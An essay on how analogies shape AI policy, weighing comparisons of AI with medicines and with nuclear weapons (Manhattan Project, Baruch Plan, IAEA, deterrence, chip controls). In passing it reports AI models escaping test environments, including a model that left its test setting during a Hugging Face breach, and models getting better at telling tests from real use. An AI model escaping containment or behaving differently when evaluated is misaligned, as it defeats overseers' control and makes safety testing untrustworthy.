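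People find it harder to notice an analogy when the two cases look different. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example as a guide to another, but do so much less when the examples come from different fields and look different. Other psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary life, where people look for comparisons to make a point. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes how Trench and Minervino addressed this objection in 2015 by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue persuasively about a situation with the same structure as one in the film. The film was used by 70 percent of participants when the situation also looked like the film, and by 30 percent when it did not. Experts are better at noticing analogies between cases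 that look different, at least in their own field.

These findings may explain why people who think about AI readily recall *The Terminator*, which is full of computers and robots. A warhead looks nothing like a chatbot, so probably few people would compare the two unprompted. Most have seen the comparison in public statements and headlines, which work much like Gick and Holyoak's hint. If so, whoever supplies a comparison has a lot of influence over which past events people compare AI to, although this is an inference from experiments on very different problems.

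### Matching the parts

Structure-mapping theory is the most influential account of matching. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, divides what a person knows about a case into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute belongs to a single object, such as the yellow colour of the sun. A relation connects two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. To make an analogy, people pair up the objects in the two cases, drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. A pupil who hears that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. She concludes that the electron goes around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

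People don't keep every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, which is that people prefer relations belonging to a connected system, such as a chain of cause and effect. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, pulls the sun and a planet towards each other with equal force. That force accelerates the lighter body more, so the planet orbits the sun. In the atom, an electrical force that weakens with distance in the same way pulls on the electron, which is lighter than the nucleus. Temperature is not part of this system, so people ignore it. Physicists later found that electrons do not travel in orbits like planets, so even a tightly connected match can produce a false conclusion.

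The theory also helps to separate serious objections to an AI comparison from trivial ones. A difference in attributes, such as a warhead being made of metal and a model of numbers, becomes serious when it affects the relations that a person's conclusion depends on. Anyone who can access a file of numbers can copy it, so a person who proposes inspecting AI models as warheads are inspected has to deal with copying. The same difference doesn't matter to someone who is only saying that both technologies are frightening.

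### Carrying a conclusion across

Once the parts match, people use what they know about the old case to fill gaps in the new one. The online post *analogy bank for ai safety* illustrates this with cigarettes. Governments regulate cigarettes, AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, and so governments should regulate AI. The argument works only if AI shares the feature that justifies regulating cigarettes. If that feature is, for example, that smokers become addicted before they are old enough to choose sensibly, the argument would support rules for teenagers' AI companions but would have little to do with the risk of human extinction.

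Irrelevant resemblances can sway people too. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis in which a small democracy faced attack by an aggressive neighbour. Some students read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that officials were meeting in Winston Churchill Hall, details that recall the Second World War. Others read about refugees in small boats and a meeting in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War. The details had no bearing on what anyone should do, but students who read the Second World War version were more in favour of intervening.

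Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. All these samples are small, and the students advising on an imaginary crisis faced no consequences for bad advice. But coaches evaluate players for a living, so expertise does not seem to protect people completely from irrelevant comparisons.

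Munich is the best-known example of a historical lesson that people apply to almost any situation. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. *History, Learning, and International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, describes how people came to draw the lesson that a government must either appease an aggressor or resist, and that appeasement always invites more aggression. People who apply this lesson do not consider that a government might combine the two.

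Decision-makers take much more from a historical analogy than advice about what to do. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to send combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. He found that they used past conflicts to define the situation, judge the stakes and find possible responses, and to assess each response's chance of success, morality and dangers. Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea saw one country invading another rather than a civil war. They thought intervention could succeed, but feared that China would join in, as it had in Korea. Khong argues that this fear helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over a heavier attack. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, compared American intervention with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and expected it to fail too.

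A person who compares AI with nuclear weapons may also come to see AI development as a race between states with national survival at stake, look to treaties for an answer, and think it immoral for a private company to build the technology at all. She could have good grounds for one of these beliefs and none for the others. But because all three come from the same vivid case, she can easily accept them together without noticing that each needs its own evidence.

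### Checking the comparison

Gentner lists three tests for an analogy. The parts must correspond consistently, the conclusions must not contradict what people already know about the new case, and the conclusions should be relevant to the purpose of the analogy, if it has one. An analogy can fail a test and still work. The mines in the fortress story threaten the army, whereas the rays in the hospital threaten the healthy tissue, so the army and the rays have different roles at this point. The solution still works because it requires only that a single concentrated attack is impossible.

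The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught American officials a practical way to compare a present situation with a past one, and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. They then list the similarities and differences between the two cases before drawing any lesson.

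One of their cases is the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine influenza. Health officials thought of the pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the injection before the government stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. The pandemic never came. A list of likenesses and differences would have included an important likeness, that the new virus seemed to be related to the one from 1918. The differences were that the new virus had not spread beyond the base and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza. These differences did not rule out a pandemic, but they were a reason to make the vaccine, store it and wait.

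### A worked example: AI and medicines

Most Americans seem to want AI regulated like new medicines. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Seventy-three percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". Only 12 percent opposed strong regulation. The question came from a campaign group, and it mentioned extensive testing as well as pharmaceuticals, so some of those who agreed may have wanted the testing without thinking about medicines.

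The obvious match pairs the drug company with the AI developer, the drug with the model, patients with users, and the drug regulator with a new agency for AI. A list in the manner of Neustadt and May might then look like this:

| Stage | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | A company can test a drug or a model before release and find many of its faults. | Drug trials mainly put volunteers at risk, but a test of an AI agent can harm outsiders. |
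| Approval | A regulator can refuse permission until the company supplies good evidence. | Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. |
| Recall | The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it, much as a company withdraws a drug. | Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which, unlike tablets, never run out. |

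The comparison between drugs and AI fits best on the burden of proof. A drug company has to produce evidence before it may sell a drug, and a government could give an AI agency the same power to refuse approval. Most of the people who chose this answer probably had something like that in mind.

The analogy with medicines is much weaker when it comes to what a test can show. A tablet in a trial is chemically the same as the one in the pharmacy, and human bodies change little from year to year, whereas users keep giving a model new tools and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a good trial result.

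Even drug trials miss some side effects. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because the usual upper limit when no cases appear is 3 divided by the number of volunteers. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Monitoring a product and withdrawing it if necessary works for harms that strike one patient at a time, and it might work for fraud or bad medical advice from a chatbot, but it can't work if the first failure kills everyone.

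Drug regulators don't demand proof of safety. They approve chemotherapy, which makes many patients very ill, because untreated cancer is worse. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent thought that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. That is stricter than the standard for medicines, so some people who asked for drug-style rules may want stricter rules than those.

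American drug companies must submit their plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they first give a new drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. An AI regulator built on this model would examine dangerous tests as well as releases. This oversight of trials is the part of drug regulation that best fits the July breach of Hugging Face, which happened during testing, before there was a finished model to approve. Someone who thinks of drug regulation only as testing before sale would miss this, and might think the breach counts against the comparison.

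Opponents of such rules can cite the same history. A new medicine often takes more than ten years to reach patients, and some people die waiting for it. AI companies replace their leading models within months. Whether such a delay would be justified for AI depends on how dangerous the models are, and the history of medicines provides no evidence about that.

### One technology, 55 comparisons

*AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI and the issues each one brings to policymakers' attention. People who see AI as a product think of safety standards and purchasing rules. Those who call it the new electricity think about its use across industries and who gains or loses. Those who compare it with nuclear weapons worry about races between states, and those who regard it as a field of science want researchers to be free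 to publish. Someone who thinks AI is largely a trick will expect progress to stall and may suspect that the excitement distracts from existing social problems.

Every analogy also leaves something out. Maas argues that people who treat AI as a product can overlook dangers that arise while companies are developing it, as well as damage to fundamental rights that does not look like harm to a consumer. Analogies can even contradict one another. According to the Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, people who call AI a black box assume nobody can understand how it works, while those who call it an organism expect scientists to find out.

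The analogy a judge chooses can determine whether a company is liable for what its chatbot says. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. A judge who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of search engine might extend this protection to it. If the judge decides instead that the chatbot creates its own content, the company could be liable when the chatbot makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person. Maas thinks this second reading would make many chatbots much less profitable.

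Comparisons also affect the argument over whether developers should publish AI that criminals could misuse. In computer security, disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can then repair it. Maas warns against assuming the same for AI. If a model is good at deceiving people, the flaw lies in how people trust one another, which no company can patch. In Gentner's terms, the relation between disclosure and repair does not carry over, although both cases involve computers.

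It is harder to say how far a comparison causes a policy, because people may sometimes choose a comparison that suits a policy they already favour. For more than a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas thinks this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military may have liked the word because it already wanted responsibility for operations there. Social media companies have similarly resisted the label "media company", presumably to avoid the rules that come with it.

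Studies of such questions are also hard to combine. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that scholars often invent new categories for each study of political metaphors, which leads to inconsistent results. To create a shared list, he sorted 685 metaphors from a database, compared them with 82 earlier studies and arrived at 49 frames. One of his examples is the AI "race" metaphor, which draws attention to speed and away from safety.

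Maas argues that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for the comparison itself, since any two things are alike in some way, but the conclusions people draw from it can be wrong. Nobody was wrong to notice a resemblance between the viruses of 1976 and 1918, but anyone who concluded that a pandemic was certain was mistaken.

### Whether to use analogies at all

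Some people who study AI risk would prefer to argue without analogies. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, accepts that analogies can explain or illustrate an unfamiliar idea, but thinks they are generally bad arguments. His main complaint is that people choose them selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. These examples show that a careful upbringing can fail or succeed, but not how likely an AI is to turn on the people who trained it. To estimate that, he says, people would have to look for every relevant example, including the ones that don't suit their case.

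David Manheim, one of Barnett's readers, replied that the alternative to analogy also depends on comparisons. Barnett had called his own expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but Manheim thought such informal reasoning was itself rooted in metaphor, and so was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". When an analogy is open, other people can at least see the argument. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter goes further and holds that people cannot think about anything without analogies.

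If Hofstadter is right that people can't avoid thinking in analogies, that doesn't make their conclusions more reliable. A doctor can't avoid forming a first impression of a patient either, but she still orders a blood test to check it. Barnett does not ask people to give up every analogy, so he and his critics disagree less than they seem to. They differ mostly on how far to rely on a comparison when direct evidence is scarce.

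The amount of direct evidence depends on the question. Researchers can test today's models, so there is little reason to draw conclusions about them from chimpanzees. But nobody can test a superintelligence, so any forecast about one has to start from something else, such as an animal, an earlier technology or a chatbot. The chatbot is probably the closest of these, but it is also the easiest to mistake for direct evidence, because people call both things AI and may forget that they are making a comparison.

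Chris Leong, who also replied to Barnett, suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should add a plausible rival analogy and explain where AI lies between the two. Psychological research gives this some support. Gentner reports that people who compare two cases carefully notice both the structure the cases share and the differences between matched parts. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested the idea that people who work out a general principle from concrete stories will find it easier to apply to a new problem.

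Ordinary software would be a good rival to the medicine analogy. Software companies release programs with faults and fix them later, which is acceptable because most faults do little damage and the company can reach most copies. Drug companies test first because a patient may never recover. A hosted chatbot that gives bad tax advice is more like software, since its owner can correct it overnight and the customer can file again. An open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like a medicine, and in one respect worse, because the people it harms, unlike patients, never agreed to the risk.

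## The comparison with nuclear weapons

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for very different purposes. A September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the limits of the comparison, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval translated into Russian, gives several examples. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. When people ask Sam Altman how to regulate AI, he often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

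American officials mostly use the comparison to argue for speed. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme for advanced AI similar to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". According to the podcast Angry Planet, the President and the Energy Department have repeatedly used much the same phrase.

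Others use the comparison to argue for limits. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, wants an AI treaty with inspections, modelled on Cold War nuclear arms deals. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former Pentagon war planner argues that the United States should both stay ahead in AI and borrow everything that worked on nuclear weapons, from deterrence to export controls.

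The Manhattan Project is an odd model for a race. In August 1939, Szilard wrote a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having one, yet almost all the scientists kept working. Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks mentions that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. Critics of the AI race conclude that fear of a rival can keep a project going after the rival has stopped competing. But Chinese companies publish capable models, so American companies clearly have competitors, even if nobody outside China knows how hard its government is trying to build superintelligence.

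### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Szilard quickly saw that if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms and the reaction would grow very fast. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its neutron measurements that spring. American physicists agreed to hold back their papers only in 1940, when Europe was already at war.

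Secrecy may have done some good after that. Enrico Fermi's group kept quiet about its finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

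*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that scholars draw different lessons for AI from this. Katja Grace concludes that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success, though he probably made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project. He expects that rival AI teams would also stay close behind, so a company that put off safety research until it was about to build powerful AI would have very little time for it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think secrecy can do harm, because organisations that hide their work make worse decisions and lose the trust they need to cooperate.

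Szilard was trying to hide an idea that any good laboratory could discover. His failure is therefore better evidence about whether AI training methods can be kept secret than about whether model weights can, because weights are a specific file that nobody can rediscover by experiment. Stealing weights would also matter more than stealing a bomb design. The spy Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium and did not test a copy until 1949. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

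### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller told a small group of physicists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If fusion heated a patch of air faster than it lost energy, mainly as radiation, the fire would ignite the surrounding air and spread across the world.

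Hans Bethe checked the figures, found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up a full calculation, using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still found that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, whatever the temperature. Their report is dated 1946, a year after the first test.

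People who worry about AI cite this episode as a precedent for estimating the chance of disaster before going ahead. Arthur Compton, who supervised the early research, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence.

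Nobody has an equation for the risk from advanced AI. The physicists knew the laws that govern radiation and had a fair idea of how often nuclei fuse, so they could work out a worst case. Tegmark's figure of about 90 percent for his constant depends on assumptions about how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, and other researchers would choose different assumptions. Asking companies for a number would at least make them state their assumptions, but it would not give the kind of reassurance the nitrogen calculation did.

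Even good physicists sometimes got such calculations wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Ord uses this case in *The Precipice* (2020) to warn against relying on a single calculation when everyone's life depends on it. The decision of the 1940s is also a poor model because a few people made it in secret on behalf of everybody else.

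### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, many scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and governments briefly took the idea seriously. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a senior public official, published a plan for it. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs, because much of the same equipment is used for both power stations and weapons, and an inspector who found a uranium plant would have to guess what its owner intended. So the committee proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national plant of this kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

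Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan was never adopted.

Townhall's war planner concludes that the leading country will not give up its lead in return for a promise, and that the United States should not stop developing AI while China continues. The researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have made American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that does the same. Both describe the same problem, which is that whichever country had to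 act first would have been vulnerable if the other broke its word.

Perhaps no version of the plan would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had written the plan, and he may never have intended to give it up. If so, the plan's failure is weak evidence that a better-designed agreement would fail. Unlike the bomb in 1946, AI is not a single country's monopoly, so an agreement would preserve less of a lead for any one country. But more governments and companies would have to accept it.

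### The treaty and the agency

Governments eventually built a less ambitious system. President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 that countries could have nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they agreed not to make weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Its five recognised nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material.

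The inspectors work like auditors. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors weigh samples, check the records, seal containers and install cameras. They look for missing amounts large enough to make a bomb. The agency sets this threshold at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the accounts do not add up, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot make the country stop.

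Many people would like an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed allowing powerful chips only in countries with good enough domestic AI laws, according to Minval's translation of the Foreign Affairs essay. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the whole approach "conceptually flawed", because AI is a general-purpose technology. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review also doubt that anyone could copy the IAEA directly. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but software changes quickly and is easy to hide. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules even on nuclear material, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is.

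An older dispute over nuclear tests suggests a way round some of this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a year a complete test ban should allow. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. Mauricio Baker, another of the scholars Hatz covers, similarly thinks inspectors could verify compliance with an AI treaty if it concentrated on things they can check, such as chips, and if governments developed the methods early.

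Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading to other countries. The United States and China do not yet share such an interest in limiting AI. Critics of the treaty have long complained that it protects a privileged group of countries, and countries without advanced chips could say the same about an AI treaty.

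### Deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back. An attacker might destroy most of the other side's cities but not all of its missiles and submarines, and the remaining weapons could destroy the attacker in return. This is usually called mutual assured destruction. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider it central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

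In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues proposed an AI version of mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, a rival could sabotage the attempt. The rival might corrupt the training by hacking or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each country would know this, so none would try to build a superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his colleagues think governments would have these motives anyway, so they see the proposal as partly a description of the existing situation.

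The two kinds of deterrence differ in when a country has to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a leader responds to an attack that satellites and radar can detect. A saboteur has to act before the superintelligence exists, based on a guess about what is happening inside a rival's data centre. An attack that comes too late achieves nothing, and one that comes too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. A country that expects sabotage can also spread its work over many sites or hide it. Still, even a modest chance of losing a data centre that cost billions could discourage investors.

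Both sides also have to be vulnerable. Townhall's war planner wants the United States to make sabotage a credible risk for any country that recklessly pursues superintelligence, but also insists that the United States must lead. If American sabotage would be a reasonable response to a Chinese project, Chinese leaders could reason the same way about an American one.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to two games that Cold War strategists used. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is sure that the other will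 not swerve should swerve, because losing is better than dying in a crash.

What people fear most determines which of the two games the AI race resembles. Someone who would rather risk an all-out race than let China win is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and has a reason to keep racing. Someone who thinks an all-out race would probably kill everyone is playing Chicken and has a reason to slow down even if nobody else does. Two people can therefore agree that the United States and China are in a race and still rationally disagree about what to do.

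Kluth also sees a limit to applying the Cold War games to AI. Only people made choices in those games. If AI systems act on their own, they become players too, and they may not share the human fear of catastrophe that made deterrence possible.

The same problem affects proposals to share safety technology with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI. Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz describes, suggests that the more complex a safety technology is, the more the two sides must trust each other, because explaining it can reveal secrets. An AI equivalent might also have to restrain the system itself, not only unauthorized users.

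### Chips, uranium and what people can copy

Hatz and the critics of the comparison agree on most of the differences between the two technologies but disagree about how much those differences matter.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Copying | Each new bomb needs more material | A copy of the weights costs almost nothing |
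| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Uses | Weapons, with power stations as a related technology | Almost any mental work |
| Catastrophe so far | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on that scale |

The most important similarity for policy is that both technologies depend on scarce materials. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced model requires a great many powerful chips. A few companies design these chips, a very small number of factories make them, and, according to Klyman and Piliero, more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. Governments can therefore refuse export licences, require data centres to report large purchases, or send inspectors to count chips.

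The number of chips a developer has limits how fast it can train a model. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ calculations and each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Training would take about a month with 100,000 chips, most of a year with 10,000, and almost eight years with 1,000, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A government could therefore hold a rival back by keeping it below 1,000 chips, without knowing anything about the rival's software.

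However, control of chips weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same model would need only an eighth as much computing power after two years, and 1,000 chips could train it in about a year. Physics fixes the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction, so inspectors can rely on much the same limits for decades. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and smugglers have got them past American export controls.

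People can get around controls on chips by copying a trained model's weights. Training takes a large number of chips, but the resulting file fits on a few disks, and anyone who has it can run the model on a small fraction of those chips. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, recognise that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to this. The nearest equivalent would be a bomb that anyone could copy. Limits on chips would still have some effect after a leak because each running copy needs hardware, so a criminal might run one copy of a stolen model but probably not a million.

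Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, and AI has none. A country can buy fuel for a power station and agree not to enrich uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how clear this line is for nuclear technology. France, for example, extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new fuel for power stations, and the Acheson-Lilienthal committee proposed international ownership because it thought the line was so hard to verify by inspection. Still, only a few nuclear activities cause this problem, while almost every use of AI does.

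It is less clear that private ownership makes AI harder to control. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Gibbons worries that a few chief executives can release a model that might harm millions of people. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, but the president is elected and Congress can remove him. Companies, however, have to obey the laws of the country they work in, and nuclear-armed governments are under no similar constraint. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governments should concentrate on AI at home before they try to build international frameworks.

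In War on the Rocks, Gibbons also compares how carefully the two technologies are guarded. The American military keeps its warheads safe, secure and under constant control, which it calls "surety". AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. If those models are as dangerous as some experts say, she argues, they should have the same protection as warheads. But companies can sell access to a hosted model while keeping its weights secure, so wide use does not require weak protection. The breach of Hugging Face supports her argument better than wide access does, because the model involved got out of its test environment without anyone stealing it.

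The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned fear into political action and that AI has had no similar event, since the recent escapes from test environments did little damage and don't matter to most people's daily lives. Nuclear history only partly supports this. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, while the horror was still fresh. The test ban and the telephone hotline between Washington and Moscow came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, which killed very few people. Governments may therefore act after a bad enough scare, although an escaped AI agent has not yet frightened presidents as the missiles in Cuba did.

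AI's harms may also build up slowly. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's CISAC, suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, and warns that equating it with a sudden attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Nuclear winter is the long, cold darkness that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Scientists in the 1980s worked it out with computer models, and many people took the danger seriously even though it had never happened.

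### Using the comparison without a close match

Scholars still use the comparison despite these differences. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that study nuclear history to advise on AI, and found 43. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, treaties and agencies, and safety rules within a single country. Her main finding is that these scholars mostly use the comparison in ways that do not depend on AI being much like a bomb.

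Some people borrow terms from the nuclear comparison, such as deterrence and stability, to describe how rivals behave, including how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. Others use the comparison as a warning, and the differences can be as useful as the similarities. For example, working out why IAEA-style inspection would fail for software teaches people something about AI. People who propose equally bold plans for AI can also show that such ideas are not unthinkable by pointing out that American officials seriously proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority in 1946.

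The work on domestic rules for AI draws mostly on nuclear power, not weapons, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. Before a nuclear power station may start running, its operator has to show that the risk of an accident is below a set limit. Several scholars want a similar requirement for AI companies, along with mandatory reporting of accidents and near misses. Others look at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, usually caps what it must pay and requires it to have insurance.

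Hatz's finding needs some caution because she included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and people who think it has no lessons for AI are unlikely to write such works. Her review can show how scholars use the comparison, but not whether it leads to better policy than a comparison with aviation or medicine would. She also notes these scholars' warning that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can know what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

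The critics of September 2026 disagree with her less than their titles suggest. The Foreign Affairs essay accepts that nuclear history can be a useful starting point but objects to treating it as a template. Gibbons uses the comparison herself to argue for stricter security. The critics worry about the comparison's effect outside universities. A voter who hears "Manhattan Project 2" gets only the idea of a race that the country has to win, without the many pages of differences that a scholar comparing AI with the bomb would list.

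### Whether nuclear weapons prove that control works

Many people take some comfort from the fact that the world has survived for most of a lifetime with nuclear weapons that could end civilisation. Whether that survival shows that people can control a dangerous technology depends partly on whether control means limiting who has it or preventing its use.

The record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is fairly good. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states within a decade or so. Reiner and Panda (2026), in *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, count nine today. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to make the danger sound large, but many more than nine countries could have built a bomb if they had wanted to.

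It is unclear how much credit the treaty deserves. The Foreign Affairs essay, in Minval's translation, attributes much of the restraint to pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a bomb programme. The system could not stop India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea when they were determined enough, and France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not join the treaty until 1992. This suggests that signing an AI treaty would not be enough. The nuclear treaty may still have helped, since pressure works better when there is an agreed rule to point to and inspectors who can say who has broken it.

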